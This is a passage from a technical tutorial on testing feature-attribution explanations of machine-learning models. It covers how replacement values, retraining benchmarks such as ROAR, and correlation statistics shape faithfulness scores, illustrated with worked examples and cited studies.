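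**Generative infill.** An image generator can fill a gap realistically, but it may put back the feature that the tester removed. Picard and colleagues discuss a well-known example, a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If the tester removes a patch of snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow and the output stays the same. Removing the animal can also lead the generator to add snow, which gives the classifier more of the evidence it uses. The test would then make snow look unimportant, even though the classifier relies on it almost entirely.

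### The out-of-distribution objection

Most of these replacements can produce an out-of-distribution input. The objection to them goes as follows.

1. Training adjusts a model until it gives good outputs for inputs like its training examples. It does little to fix the outputs for other inputs.
2. Overwriting a feature can produce an input unlike any training example, such as a photograph with a grey square in the sky.
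3. The model's output for that photograph depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers from which training started or the way the model reacts to the square's sharp edges.
4. The output change therefore mixes the effect of losing information with the effect of the input's strangeness.

To separate the two, let h_i be the output that the model would have given if it had learned to work without feature i. Then

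Δ_i = (f(x) − h_i) + (h_i − f(x with feature i replaced)).

The first bracket is the effect of the lost information and the second is the effect of strangeness. If the second bracket were the same for every feature, the correlation between scores and output changes would stay the same, although the two would no longer be proportional. But the second bracket usually varies between features. A grey square stands out against a clear sky and may be barely noticeable on a concrete wall, so the sky can appear to matter more than the wall for reasons unrelated to what the model learned about either.

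The trouble is that h_i doesn't exist for an ordinary model. Researchers have tried to obtain something like it by training.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much the strangeness of altered inputs can reduce a model's accuracy. They tested a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and it got 76.68% of the test photographs right. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then made the same replacement in the training photographs and trained a new model from scratch, which reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, so lost information can't explain most of the first model's drop in accuracy.

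The ROAR benchmark, short for "remove and retrain", replaces the pixels that an explanation method scores highest, trains new models on the modified images, and measures their accuracy. It does this for the top 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of pixels in every training and test image, training five models each time. A good method should find the pixels whose removal lowers accuracy most, even after retraining. The original study tested 18 methods on three image collections, which required 540 modified datasets.

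Raw gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random scores on every dataset and at every level of removal. The same methods seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues didn't retrain the model. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than random scores.

Hooker and colleagues concede that retraining produces a different model, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the explanation may be wrong, or the remaining pixels may contain the same information. In the second case, the original model could have relied entirely on the removed pixels while the new one learned to use their neighbours.

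In one of their own examples, they generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried any signal about the label, and fitted a linear model. They removed features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining. With retraining, it held until they had removed all 12 uninformative features, which they took as a success for retraining. But all 16 features also shared a common source of noise. A linear model can use the uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the informative ones, so giving them weight helped the original model predict the label. The early fall in accuracy without retraining therefore at least partly reflected the original model's real reliance on those features, which retraining hid.

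In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that, for one trained model, the output unambiguously changed because the tester replaced the features. They argue that the question of what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar to the model is about a different model.

They still think strange inputs are a problem, for a different reason. People expect an importance score to reflect what a model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests it by replacing the word with a mask token. That token never appeared in this training, so the model's output for it depends largely on the model's initial weights and training settings. They call scores based on that output "socially misaligned", because the scores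 convey something different from what people think they convey.

The output change is a fact about the model, but I think it may still be a poor measure of what the model learned.

If the model will receive inputs with missing values when deployed, such as loan forms with blank fields, a blank is the right replacement for the removed feature, even if it looks strange.

### Leaks in the retraining approach

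Retraining creates its own problem. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) showed that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If an explanation correctly marks every pixel of a dog, removing those pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole. A retrained model can learn that such holes mean "dog" and stay accurate, so the benchmark gives the correct explanation a poor score.

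They split the information about the class C in an altered image x′ into three parts, where M is the mask, the map of which pixels are missing:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information, or how much knowing A reveals about B. The first term is the information in the pixels themselves, which the tester wants to measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third is what the mask would still add for someone who already had the altered image. If the image partly reveals the mask, the third term offsets the second only in part. A flat grey fill reveals the mask completely, so the third term is zero and the second is not offset at all.

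ROAD, an alternative to ROAR, replaces the removed pixels with noisy estimates from the surrounding ones, which makes the mask harder to detect, and it skips the retraining. Researchers still use it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, for example, reports ROAD results from 2026 averaged over three random seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.003. Small variation between seeds doesn't rule out a systematic bias, however, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD give better scores to blurry heat maps.

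In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) attribute ROAR's surprising results to negative scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain. These pixels are often part of the object, because a feature that two classes share can count against one of them. A retrained model can use these pixels to recognise the object.

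On three small image collections, Cai and colleagues reproduced the finding that gradient methods do worse than random when 90% of the pixels are removed. When they instead kept only the highest-scored 10%, integrated gradients did best on all three, as they had expected from theory. Retraining only the model's final layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the time, gave the same ranking about 100 times faster.

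Agreement with theory is weak evidence that a test works, particularly here. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to perform best because it compares the input with a replacement value, and their test used that same value. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, which hardly separated the methods. The test can still contradict expectations, since integrated gradients did little better than random on one large transformer model.

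### Training once on random gaps

A remedy that takes less computation is to train the model once on inputs with random gaps, before looking at any explanation. The gaps then contain no information about what an explanation selected.

Hase and colleagues trained text classifiers on the original examples plus a randomly masked copy of each, with the same label. Adding the copies lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with words missing. If the lender or laboratory replaces its old model with one trained this way, the objection about testing a different model no longer applies.

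They also compared five ways of removing tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. They trained ten copies each of two language models on two tasks, removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens, and used the loss of accuracy to measure how strange the altered inputs were to the models. Accuracy fell least when they hid the tokens from the model's attention mechanism or replaced them with a mask token. Replacing them with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than mask tokens did, and averaging over plausible substitutes was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of strangeness, since a fluent substitute can change what a sentence means. When the models were trained on inputs with missing tokens, the differences between the methods almost vanished.

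In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, then remove random subsets of the top-scored features, never removing a larger share than was masked during fine-tuning. To check the test, they added increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation, which gave them a set of explanations whose correct order they knew. The table shows how well four tests recovered that order for Grad-CAM heat maps when removing important features. A value of −1 means the order was exactly right, and +1 means it was exactly reversed.

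| Test | CIFAR-100 images | Tiny ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Limited random removal, no fine-tuning | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

Plain removal got the order nearly backwards on one dataset and nearly right on the other, so a tester can't assume it will work just because it worked elsewhere. F-Fidelity did best overall, but its result on CIFAR-100 was far from perfect. On two text datasets with a simpler model, plain removal recovered the order about as well as F-Fidelity.

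### How the replacement decides the winner

In a study dated June 2024 and released in December 2025, Picard and colleagues measured how much the replacement value affects incremental deletion. They applied more than 15 explanation methods to over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and repeated the test with a range of replacements (11 across the whole study), including fixed colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking changed substantially with the replacement. Rankings were similarly unstable on a second type of image model.

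They then scored each replacement on how well it removed information and how far it pushed the image from the training data, judged by the model's internal representation. Replacements that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data. Many replacements were not neutral, since the model confidently assigned a class to images containing nothing else. Picard and colleagues propose computing an image that brings the activity just before the model's final layer to zero. This gave a better compromise between the two scores, but the tester has to compute a new image for every model.

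A replacement can also directly favour a particular explanation. Covert and colleagues showed this on 100 handwritten digits. They produced explanations by removing pixels in one of two ways, setting them to zero or using a surrogate model. They then ran incremental deletion with each kind of removal, and with a separate model trained from the start with missing pixels. The scores measure how much the model's error grew, so higher is better.

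| Explanation | Test uses zeros | Test uses surrogate | Test uses separately trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, zeros | 10.286 | 0.466 | 0.690 |
| Shapley values, surrogate | 4.443 | 3.151 | 3.728 |
| Leave-one-out, zeros | 4.797 | 0.403 | 0.449 |
| Leave-one-out, surrogate | 1.486 | 0.426 | 0.300 |

For Shapley values, the explanation that removed pixels the same way as the test won by a wide margin each time. For leave-one-out, zeros won clearly when the test used zeros, but matching made almost no difference when the test used the surrogate. This fits the earlier finding that removing one pixel barely affects the surrogate, so leave-one-out has little to rank. Covert and colleagues note that the separately trained model also favours explanations that account for what the remaining pixels reveal, so it isn't a neutral test.

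Cai and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this dependence. They argue that an explanation that compares the input with black makes sense only relative to black, so the test should also replace features with black. That is right for checking whether software has computed one explanation correctly, but not for comparing two explanations that use different replacement values, because whichever value the test uses will favour one of them.

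### From many deletions to one

All of these experiments removed many features at once, and their results carry over to single deletion to different degrees.

Single-deletion tests depend just as much on the replacement value. This dependence appears in the lender's model even though only one feature is removed at a time and there are no interactions or unusual inputs.

The out-of-distribution problem is probably smaller when only one feature is removed. One patch out of 196 is about half a per cent of a photograph, compared with the 90% removed for Hooker and colleagues' most striking figures. Picard and colleagues found that incremental deletion gets most of its score from the early steps, while the images still resemble the training data. But one patch carries little information, so removing it may change the output only slightly, and much of that change could still come from the altered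 image being unlike the training data. None of these experiments measured how much. In a table with four columns or a sentence of five words, a single removal replaces a fifth or more of the input, and the problem may be as serious as in the experiments on text.

Most of ROAR's leaks don't occur in a single-deletion test. The test removes every feature in turn, including those with negative scores, so the choice of removals carries no information about the explanation. Retraining is a poor fit because it would require a new model for every feature, and each model could learn to use a missing pixel's neighbours instead. Training one model on inputs with randomly missing features is more practical, provided that some of those inputs are missing only one feature. Hase and colleagues removed at least half the tokens from their masked copies, far more than a single-deletion test removes.

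### A procedure for choosing

1. Use the unit that the explanation scores, if removing one unit changes the output measurably. Otherwise group the units and add up their scores.
2. Before looking at any results, choose at least two replacements that fail in different ways, such as a fixed value and values sampled from other examples. If the explanation has its own replacement value, include it.
3. Run the model on an input made up entirely of each replacement. If it confidently predicts a class, the replacement carries information, and the tester should choose another or report the problem.
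4. Run the whole test with each replacement on the same inputs. For replacements that involve chance, repeat the run with several random seeds.
5. Report every result, including the ones that disagree. Akter and colleagues recommend this after three removal tests gave three different verdicts on two brain-scan models: one favoured the first, one favoured the second, and one found no difference.
6. If one explanation wins with one replacement and loses with another, treat the comparison as having no result.

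Under the last rule, the two explanations of the lender's model can't be ranked by correlation, because one scores higher when the removed feature is set to zero and the other scores higher when it is set to the average applicant's value. The half point for income is still an error, because replacing income with either value doesn't change the output.

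## How to compare the scores with the output changes

After removing each feature one at a time, a tester has a list of importance scores and a list of output changes. How well the lists agree depends on both the explanation and how the tester compares them.

### Which output to record

A classifier first computes a logit for each class, a number with no upper or lower limit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes a single logit is enough, and it equals the log-odds. Suppose that

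logit = 5a + 2b + c,

and that all three features have the value 1. The logit is 8 and the probability is 0.9997. The table shows what happens when the tester replaces each feature with zero. The loss here is minus the logarithm of the probability, the quantity that most classifiers minimise in training.

| Feature removed | Fall in logit | Fall in probability | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0.0471 | 0.0483 |
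| b | 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| c | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

As in the earlier log-odds example, scores proportional to the changes in the logit are far from proportional to the changes in probability, which are in a ratio of roughly 82 to 4 to 1. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of changes is still about 0.98, so a tester who looked only at the correlation would barely notice the difference.

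The probability ratios also depend on the starting probability. If the formula were 5a + 2b + c − 8, each feature would contribute as much to the logit as before, but the probability would start at 0.5. Removing a, b or c alone would lower it by 0.49, 0.38 or 0.23, a ratio of about 2.1 to 1.6 to 1.

The tester should therefore record whichever output the explanation describes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, allow either the probability or the logit, but they hold the class fixed. This matters when a removal changes the model's decision. Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.6 for "dog", and removing a patch changes the probabilities to 0.1 for "dog" and 0.9 for "cat". The output change for "dog" is 0.5. Recording the highest probability each time would give −0.3, as if the patch had been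 evidence against the prediction.

When there are more than two classes, a logit can change without any change in the probabilities. If a feature adds 3 to the logit of every class, removing it lowers the logit for "dog" by 3 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Recording the difference between the "dog" logit and the highest logit among the other classes avoids this problem.

Using a loss computed from the true label also changes what the test measures. The test then measures whether features help the model to be right, so removing a feature that misled the model lowers the loss. An explanation of why the model gave its answer isn't meant to show whether features help it to be right.

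Models that predict a quantity, such as a price or a temperature, have only one natural output. A tester can compare output changes for temperature with those for wind speed by dividing each change by the standard deviation of the quantity.

### Signed or absolute values

The output changes for the lender's applicant were 3, 2, −1 and 0, where the −1 was for existing debts. An explanation with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 has the right size for every effect but wrongly shows existing debts as helping the applicant. The correlation between the scores and the output changes is 0.85 with the signs kept, but rises to 1 if the tester takes the absolute values of both.

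Signed scores therefore need a signed comparison. Some explanations have no signs because the method takes the absolute value of a gradient, or squares it. If 3, 2, 1 and 0 came from such a method, they would be exactly right about size, but comparing them with signed output changes would still give 0.85. The tester has to know which kind of score it is, because wrong signs and missing signs can produce the same result.

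### What the statistics ignore

Write s_i for the importance score of feature i, and s̄ and Δ̄ for the averages of the scores and of the output changes. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(s_i − s̄)(Δ_i − Δ̄) / √(Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(Δ_i − Δ̄)²).

The Pearson correlation is unaffected by the scale of the scores, as a test of proportionality requires. But it subtracts the averages, so it is also unaffected by adding a constant to every score.

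The Spearman correlation replaces each number with its rank and ignores everything except the order. If d_i is the difference between feature i's two ranks and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

With ties, the tester gives tied features their average rank and puts the ranks into Pearson's formula.

Cosine similarity is Pearson's formula without the subtraction:

cos = Σs_i·Δ_i / √(Σs_i² · ΣΔ_i²).

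Multiplying the scores by a positive constant doesn't change it, but adding a constant can. Of these three statistics, it is the only one that reaches its maximum of 1 only if the scores are a positive multiple of the output changes.

A regression line through the origin fits Δ_i = b·s_i + e_i, where

b = Σs_i·Δ_i / Σs_i².

The slope b converts scores into units of output, and the residual e_i is the part of feature i's output change that its scaled score doesn't account for. The squared residuals add up to (1 − cos²)·ΣΔ_i², so the overall fit gives no information beyond the cosine. The individual residuals are more useful because they show which features have inaccurate scores.

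The table shows these statistics for six sets of scores for the lender's applicant. The last column is the average of (s_i − Δ_i)², which is sensitive to both the scale of the scores and any constant added to them.

| Scores | Pearson | Spearman | Cosine | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 3, 2, −1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct times ten: 30, 20, −10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 283.5 |
| Correct plus one: 4, 3, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
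| Faulty: 2, 3, −1, 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Repayment record exaggerated: 100, 2, −1, 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.81 | 2,352 |
| Debts with the wrong sign: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 1 |

In the third row, the explanation gives a point to income, which the model never uses, and nothing to debts, which lowered the rating, yet both correlations are perfect. A high correlation is therefore a weaker result than proportionality, and neither it nor a high cosine similarity can replace a separate check that unused features score zero. If the correct explanation were changed only to give income half a point, its cosine similarity would still be 0.99. With hundreds of features, rounding would hide one such mistake.

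Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it misses the same errors in size as incremental deletion does. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of scores of 1, 2 and 3 and scores of 1, 1.1 and 100, which have the same Spearman correlation with any set of output changes. If the output changes were 1, 2 and 3, the second set of scores would have a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with them, which is lower than the first set's 1 but would be considered good in most papers.

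Spearman has the opposite problem when most features hardly matter, because it counts a swap between two negligible features like any other swap. Suppose five of 100 features have large effects and the other 95 have tiny effects that differ slightly. An explanation that ranks the five correctly and puts the other 95 in random order will get a Spearman correlation of about 0.14 on average. Its Pearson correlation could be close to 1, because Pearson depends mostly on the few largest values, as with the probabilities above.

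Both correlations are undefined when every output change is the same. For x1 + x2 + x3 at (1, 1, 1), scores of 1, 1 and 1 are exactly right, but the correlation formula divides zero by zero, while the cosine is 1. Software that skips such inputs, or records them as zero, will distort the average.

### One input at a time, or all together

With many inputs, a tester can compute one correlation per input and average them, or pool the features of all the inputs into a single correlation. The two methods can give completely different results.

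Suppose the output changes are 1, 2 and 3 for one input and 11, 12 and 13 for another, and an explanation gives scores of 3, 2 and 1 for the first and 13, 12 and 11 for the second. The explanation ranks the features in reverse order for both inputs, so the correlation within each input is −1. Pooling the six pairs gives a correlation of +0.95, because the second input has both larger scores and larger output changes.

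Pooling can also give a good explanation a low correlation. Many methods rescale their scores to add up to 1 for each input. Rescaling the correct scores for these two inputs keeps them proportional to the output changes within each input, but the pooled correlation is only 0.13.

An importance score applies to one feature of one input, so calculating a correlation for each input and averaging them fits the test better than pooling all the inputs. Reporting their spread also helps, since an average of 0.5 could come from an explanation that is mediocre on every input or from one that is excellent on most inputs and backwards on the rest. Pooling makes sense only if the explanation is also supposed to show that features matter more for one input than for another.

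### Correlation measures in use

Software toolkits implement these comparisons under confusingly similar names. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists "Faithfulness Estimate" and "Faithfulness Correlation" as separate measures, along with two different measures called monotonicity.

The faithfulness estimate is Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's correlation between importance scores and drops in probability, described earlier. On tabular data, they allowed LIME and SHAP 100 samples per explanation and reported the correlations in a chart. They also computed the estimate for their own network on handwritten digits, removing the network's learned concepts instead of pixels.

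Their network's score for a feature is a coefficient, but zeroing the coefficient removes the coefficient times the feature's value from the output. They standardise the tabular features, so any value below the average is negative. A feature with a coefficient of 2 and a value of −1 has a positive score, yet removing it raises the output. If the test uses the coefficients alone, it can give the network a worse result even where the network is exactly linear. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value first would solve this.

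In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) built a version of this measure into AIX360, a toolkit of explanation methods. The user gives each feature a "base value" meant to carry no information, such as zero for a pixel in a greyscale image. The software replaces the features with these values, starting with the highest-scoring one, and records the probability p_i of the originally predicted class. The result is minus the correlation between the scores and these probabilities. For a single input, this equals the Pearson correlation between the scores and the output changes, because Δ_i = f(x) − p_i and f(x) is the same for every feature.

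The toolkit's other measure, monotonicity, isn't a single-deletion test. The software starts from the base values and adds features in order of increasing importance, and the model's performance should rise with each one. For the lender's model, adding the features in the order of the correct scores gives ratings of −1, −1, 1 and 4, and the order of the faulty scores gives −1, −1, 2 and 4. Neither sequence falls, so the measure doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

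Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) introduced the faithfulness correlation in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. Like the correlation version of sensitivity-n, it correlates the summed scores of random groups of features, all of a fixed size, with the output changes from replacing each group.

In their results, the ranking of methods by faithfulness correlation changed with the group size and the replacement value, so a correlation means very little unless both are reported. On census data, with groups of two, integrated gradients scored 0.47 and raw gradients 0.30 when the replacement value was zero, but 0.33 and 0.53 when it was the average. On hospital records, with zero as the replacement, DeepLIFT came first with 0.84 for groups of ten but fell to 0.43 for groups of twenty, where integrated gradients led with 0.68.

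Bhatt and colleagues also seem to compute the measure differently from how they define it. They define it for one input, but describe computing it over at least 50 inputs at a time, from the logits after replacement instead of the changes in the logits. Within one input, using the logits instead of their changes would only flip the correlation's sign. Across inputs, the correlation would also depend on differences between the inputs' original logits, which have nothing to do with the explanation.

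### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced correlation with a squared error. They wanted a measure that was easier to optimise and that could handle random changes to the input as well as fixed replacement values. Let I be a list of the amounts by which the tester lowers each feature, and φ_i the score for feature i. Then

infidelity = average over I of (Σ I_i·φ_i − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

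The sum is the change in output that the scores predict, and the square brackets contain the actual change. A lower value is better, and zero means every prediction was exact.

To set one feature to zero, the tester sets I_i to the feature's value x_i and every other entry of I to zero. The predicted change is then x_i·φ_i, so φ_i should be a score per unit of the feature, like a gradient. Yeh and colleagues call these scores local. They call scores global if they already include the feature's value, as gradient times input does, and recommend comparing the two kinds separately.

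Confusing local and global scores produces wrong results without any error message. Suppose a feature has a weight of 3 and a value of 2, so removing it lowers the output by 6. The formula correctly predicts 2·3 = 6 from the local score of 3, but it would predict 2·6 = 12 from the global score of 6. Captum, a library of explanation tools, therefore uses real-valued changes for local scores and a list of zeros and ones for global scores. With global scores and one removal at a time, infidelity is the average of (s_i − Δ_i)², the last column of the table for the lender's applicant.

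Infidelity treats the scores as amounts of output, so it penalises a harmless change of units. Doubling the correct scores for the lender's applicant keeps their proportions perfect but gives an infidelity of 3.5, the same as giving all four features a score of zero. If the scores aren't supposed to be in units of output, the tester should multiply them by the best-fitting slope b before computing infidelity. The remaining error is (1 − cos²) times the average of Δ_i², so for a given input it ranks explanations in the same order as cosine similarity, provided that the cosines are positive.

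As with the additive fits described earlier, the best explanation depends on the choice of I. Yeh and colleagues prove that the best score is leave-one-out for single removals and the Shapley value for groups removed with certain probabilities. As single-feature changes become very small, the best score approaches the raw gradient. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a tension between matching the model at the input and matching it on average over the region the changes cover.

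Shanklin and colleagues built an example in which infidelity disagrees with two measures that rely on the top-ranked features. The model has four features and an output of 20, and removing each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The other two measures use the two features with the highest scores. One measures how far the output falls when only those two remain, and the other measures how far it falls when only those two are missing.

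| Scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fall when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Fall when the top two are missing (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation matches the single deletions exactly but ranks last on both of the other measures. The third and fourth features interact. Removing only the third lowers the output by 2 and removing only the fourth lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19.

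Shanklin and colleagues don't consider the disagreement a measurement error. A list of scores can mean that removing each feature would have a certain effect, or that the highest-scored features are enough to produce the output, and a test can check only one of these claims. They argue that the choice of which claim to test should depend on how the explanation will be used. For example, a US lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", so it matters whether the notice lists the right few factors, and a perfect infidelity score under single deletion doesn't show that it does.

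### Monotonicity and the Park function

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, start from a different idea, that a feature is important if the prediction would be imprecise without knowing its value. They keep the other features fixed, let feature i vary over its possible values, and compute the average loss compared with the original prediction:

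e_i = average over x_i of loss(f(x), f(x with x_i varied)).

Their monotonicity measure is the Spearman correlation between e_i and the absolute value of the importance score. They pair it with non-sensitivity, which counts the features for which only one of these two values is zero.

Their first experiment uses a formula with a known answer, the Park function:

f = (2/3)·e^(x0 + x1) − x3·sin(x2) + x2.

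The function takes six inputs between 0 and 1, but x4 and x5 don't appear in its formula. At the point (0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86), the raw gradient, or saliency, had a monotonicity of 0.99, compared with 0.82 for gradient times input, 0.59 for integrated gradients, and 0.12 for random scores. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that integrated gradients is unfaithful here because it ranks x0 below x2 and x3.

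The function is simple enough to work through by hand. The table gives the scores for the four inputs that matter, using zero as the starting point for integrated gradients. The expected losses assume squared error and values spread evenly between 0 and 1. These assumptions reproduce the three published correlations for the gradient methods.

| | x0 | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.16 | −0.53 |
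| Gradient times input | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.09 | −0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 | −0.27 |
| Expected loss | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| Output change, replacing with zero | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.03 | −0.53 |

The expected loss ranks x0 first, but the output change ranks it third. The actual value of x0 is 0.24, so most of the values it could have taken are larger, and some of them would raise the exponential a lot. Setting x0 to zero changes it by only 0.24. A single-deletion test therefore gives different results from those published, as the next table shows. Both single-deletion columns in that table include x4 and x5, which have scores and output changes of zero.

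| Method | Published monotonicity | Single deletion, Spearman, absolute values | Single deletion, Pearson, signed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Gradient times input overtakes the raw gradient when the test removes features instead of varying them. Its Spearman correlation is less than perfect only because it ranks x1 above x3, and the output changes for those two features differ in size by less than 0.004. Integrated gradients comes last in both Spearman columns but ties with the raw gradient when the comparison uses signs and sizes.

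These results don't show that integrated gradients is wrong. Its scores add up to 0.74, exactly the difference between the output at this point and the output with every input at zero. Its unusual ranking comes from the last two terms of the formula. With x3 at zero, x2 would add 0.56 to the output, but the product of x3 and sin(x2) subtracts 0.53. Integrated gradients divides that reduction between the two inputs, much as the Shapley value would. Removing x2 alone removes both its 0.56 contribution and the product, so the output hardly changes.

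Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez have a point that people may misread the scores. Someone who sees 0.30 and −0.27 for x2 and x3 could easily think that the model's answer depends heavily on the pair, though together they contribute only 0.03. But removing x3 alone changes the output more than any other single removal, so ranking it above x0 is correct under at least one reasonable definition of importance. The experiment shows, for one function at one point, that integrated gradients is a poor guide to which input would make the prediction least certain if it were unknown.

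Their second experiment suggests that the ranking of the methods doesn't hold for other models. On one news excerpt, with a neural network that sorts articles by topic, monotonicity was 0.00 for the raw gradient, 0.35 for gradient times input and 0.20 for integrated gradients. To keep the prediction nearly the same while the other words varied, they had to keep the top 6 words for integrated gradients, 13 for gradient times input and 17 for the raw gradient. When they kept those words and replaced the rest at random, the predicted topic stayed the same 75% to 77% of the time for all three methods. Integrated gradients therefore found the most useful group of words, although it ranked the individual words less well than gradient times input did.

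### A test on a weather model

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues used a single-deletion test in *GNN-VIEW* (October 2026) to check the explanations in a tool for people who develop weather and ocean models. The model they tested forecasts the weather six hours ahead from the state of the atmosphere at two earlier times. Its input has about 4.8 million numbers, far too many to remove one by one, so they grouped the numbers into 166 fields, each covering one variable at one of the two times over the whole globe. They then removed each field alone by setting it to its average in the training data.

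The output was the forecast of one variable at one place. The test measured the Pearson correlation between each field's share of the total importance, according to integrated gradients, and the absolute change in the output when that field was deleted, in units of the variable's standard deviation. It was run on forecasts during Hurricane Laura in 2020, on 50 forecasts chosen at random, and on 50 of the forecasts with the largest errors.

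Lucatelli and colleagues strengthen the test in two ways. They never remove the latest value of the forecast variable at the forecast location. The model copies that value straight into its output, so removing it would have a huge effect and would make any explanation that ranked it first look good. As a control that uses no explanation, they also correlate the output changes with the size of each field's values, measured from the training average. A field with large values moves further when it is removed, so it may change the forecast more for that reason alone. Integrated gradients did better than this control, and the researchers conclude that it finds the fields that drive the forecast, not just those with large values. Gradient times input also did well.

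In another check, which compares explanations from trained and untrained versions of the model, they preferred Pearson to Spearman because most scores are close to zero and would inflate a rank correlation. A few large scores can inflate Pearson instead. For the temperature forecast during the hurricane, one field had by far the largest share of the importance. With scores like that, a high correlation may mean little more than that the explanation found the most important field.

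Summing absolute scores could also make a correct explanation look bad. A field's share is the sum of the absolute scores at all its locations, but when the field is removed, its positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose one field contributes +5 in one place and −5 in another, and a second field contributes +2. The shares are 83% and 17%, but removing the first field changes nothing and removing the second changes the output by 2. The explanation would fail the test even if the model were linear and every score were exact. Summing the signed scores within each field before taking the absolute value would make the comparison with the output change fair.

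## How to test that irrelevant features score zero

As with the lender's model, scores can correlate perfectly with the output changes and still be nonzero for a feature that the formula ignores. To test for this mistake, the tester needs a feature that is known to have no effect on the output, and a single deletion can't establish that.

### What makes a feature null

Labreuche and Fossier (2018), in *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value*, define a null attribute for models that combine several criteria into one overall score. They want to explain why option y scores higher than option x. An attribute i is null for this comparison if switching it from its value in x to its value in y never changes the score, whichever other attributes already have their values from y. With U for the overall score, the condition is

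U(y on S and i, x elsewhere) = U(y on S, x elsewhere), for every set S of other attributes.

Their null-attribute axiom requires such an attribute to have an influence of zero.

For importance scores, y is the original input and x is the list of replacement values. In the notation used earlier, where v(S) is the output when only the features in S keep their real values, the condition becomes

v(S with i) = v(S), for every set S without i.

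This is the definition of a null player in game theory, someone who adds nothing to any team. A payoff of zero for null players is one of the four properties that together define the Shapley value. A feature is null if every term d_S that contains it is zero, but it has zero effect as long as those terms add up to zero.

A feature can be null for one comparison and matter in another. Labreuche and Fossier's main example is a model that rates how urgently a maritime patrol should deal with a ship. One part of it measures suspicion of illegal activity as

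0.2·h + 0.8·max(d, h),

where d and h are 1 if the patrol suspects drug smuggling or human smuggling, and 0 otherwise. If h is 1 for both ships, the result is always 1, so d is null even if it differs between the ships. If h is 0 for both, changing d from 0 to 1 raises the result from 0 to 0.8.

### Similar properties with confusing names

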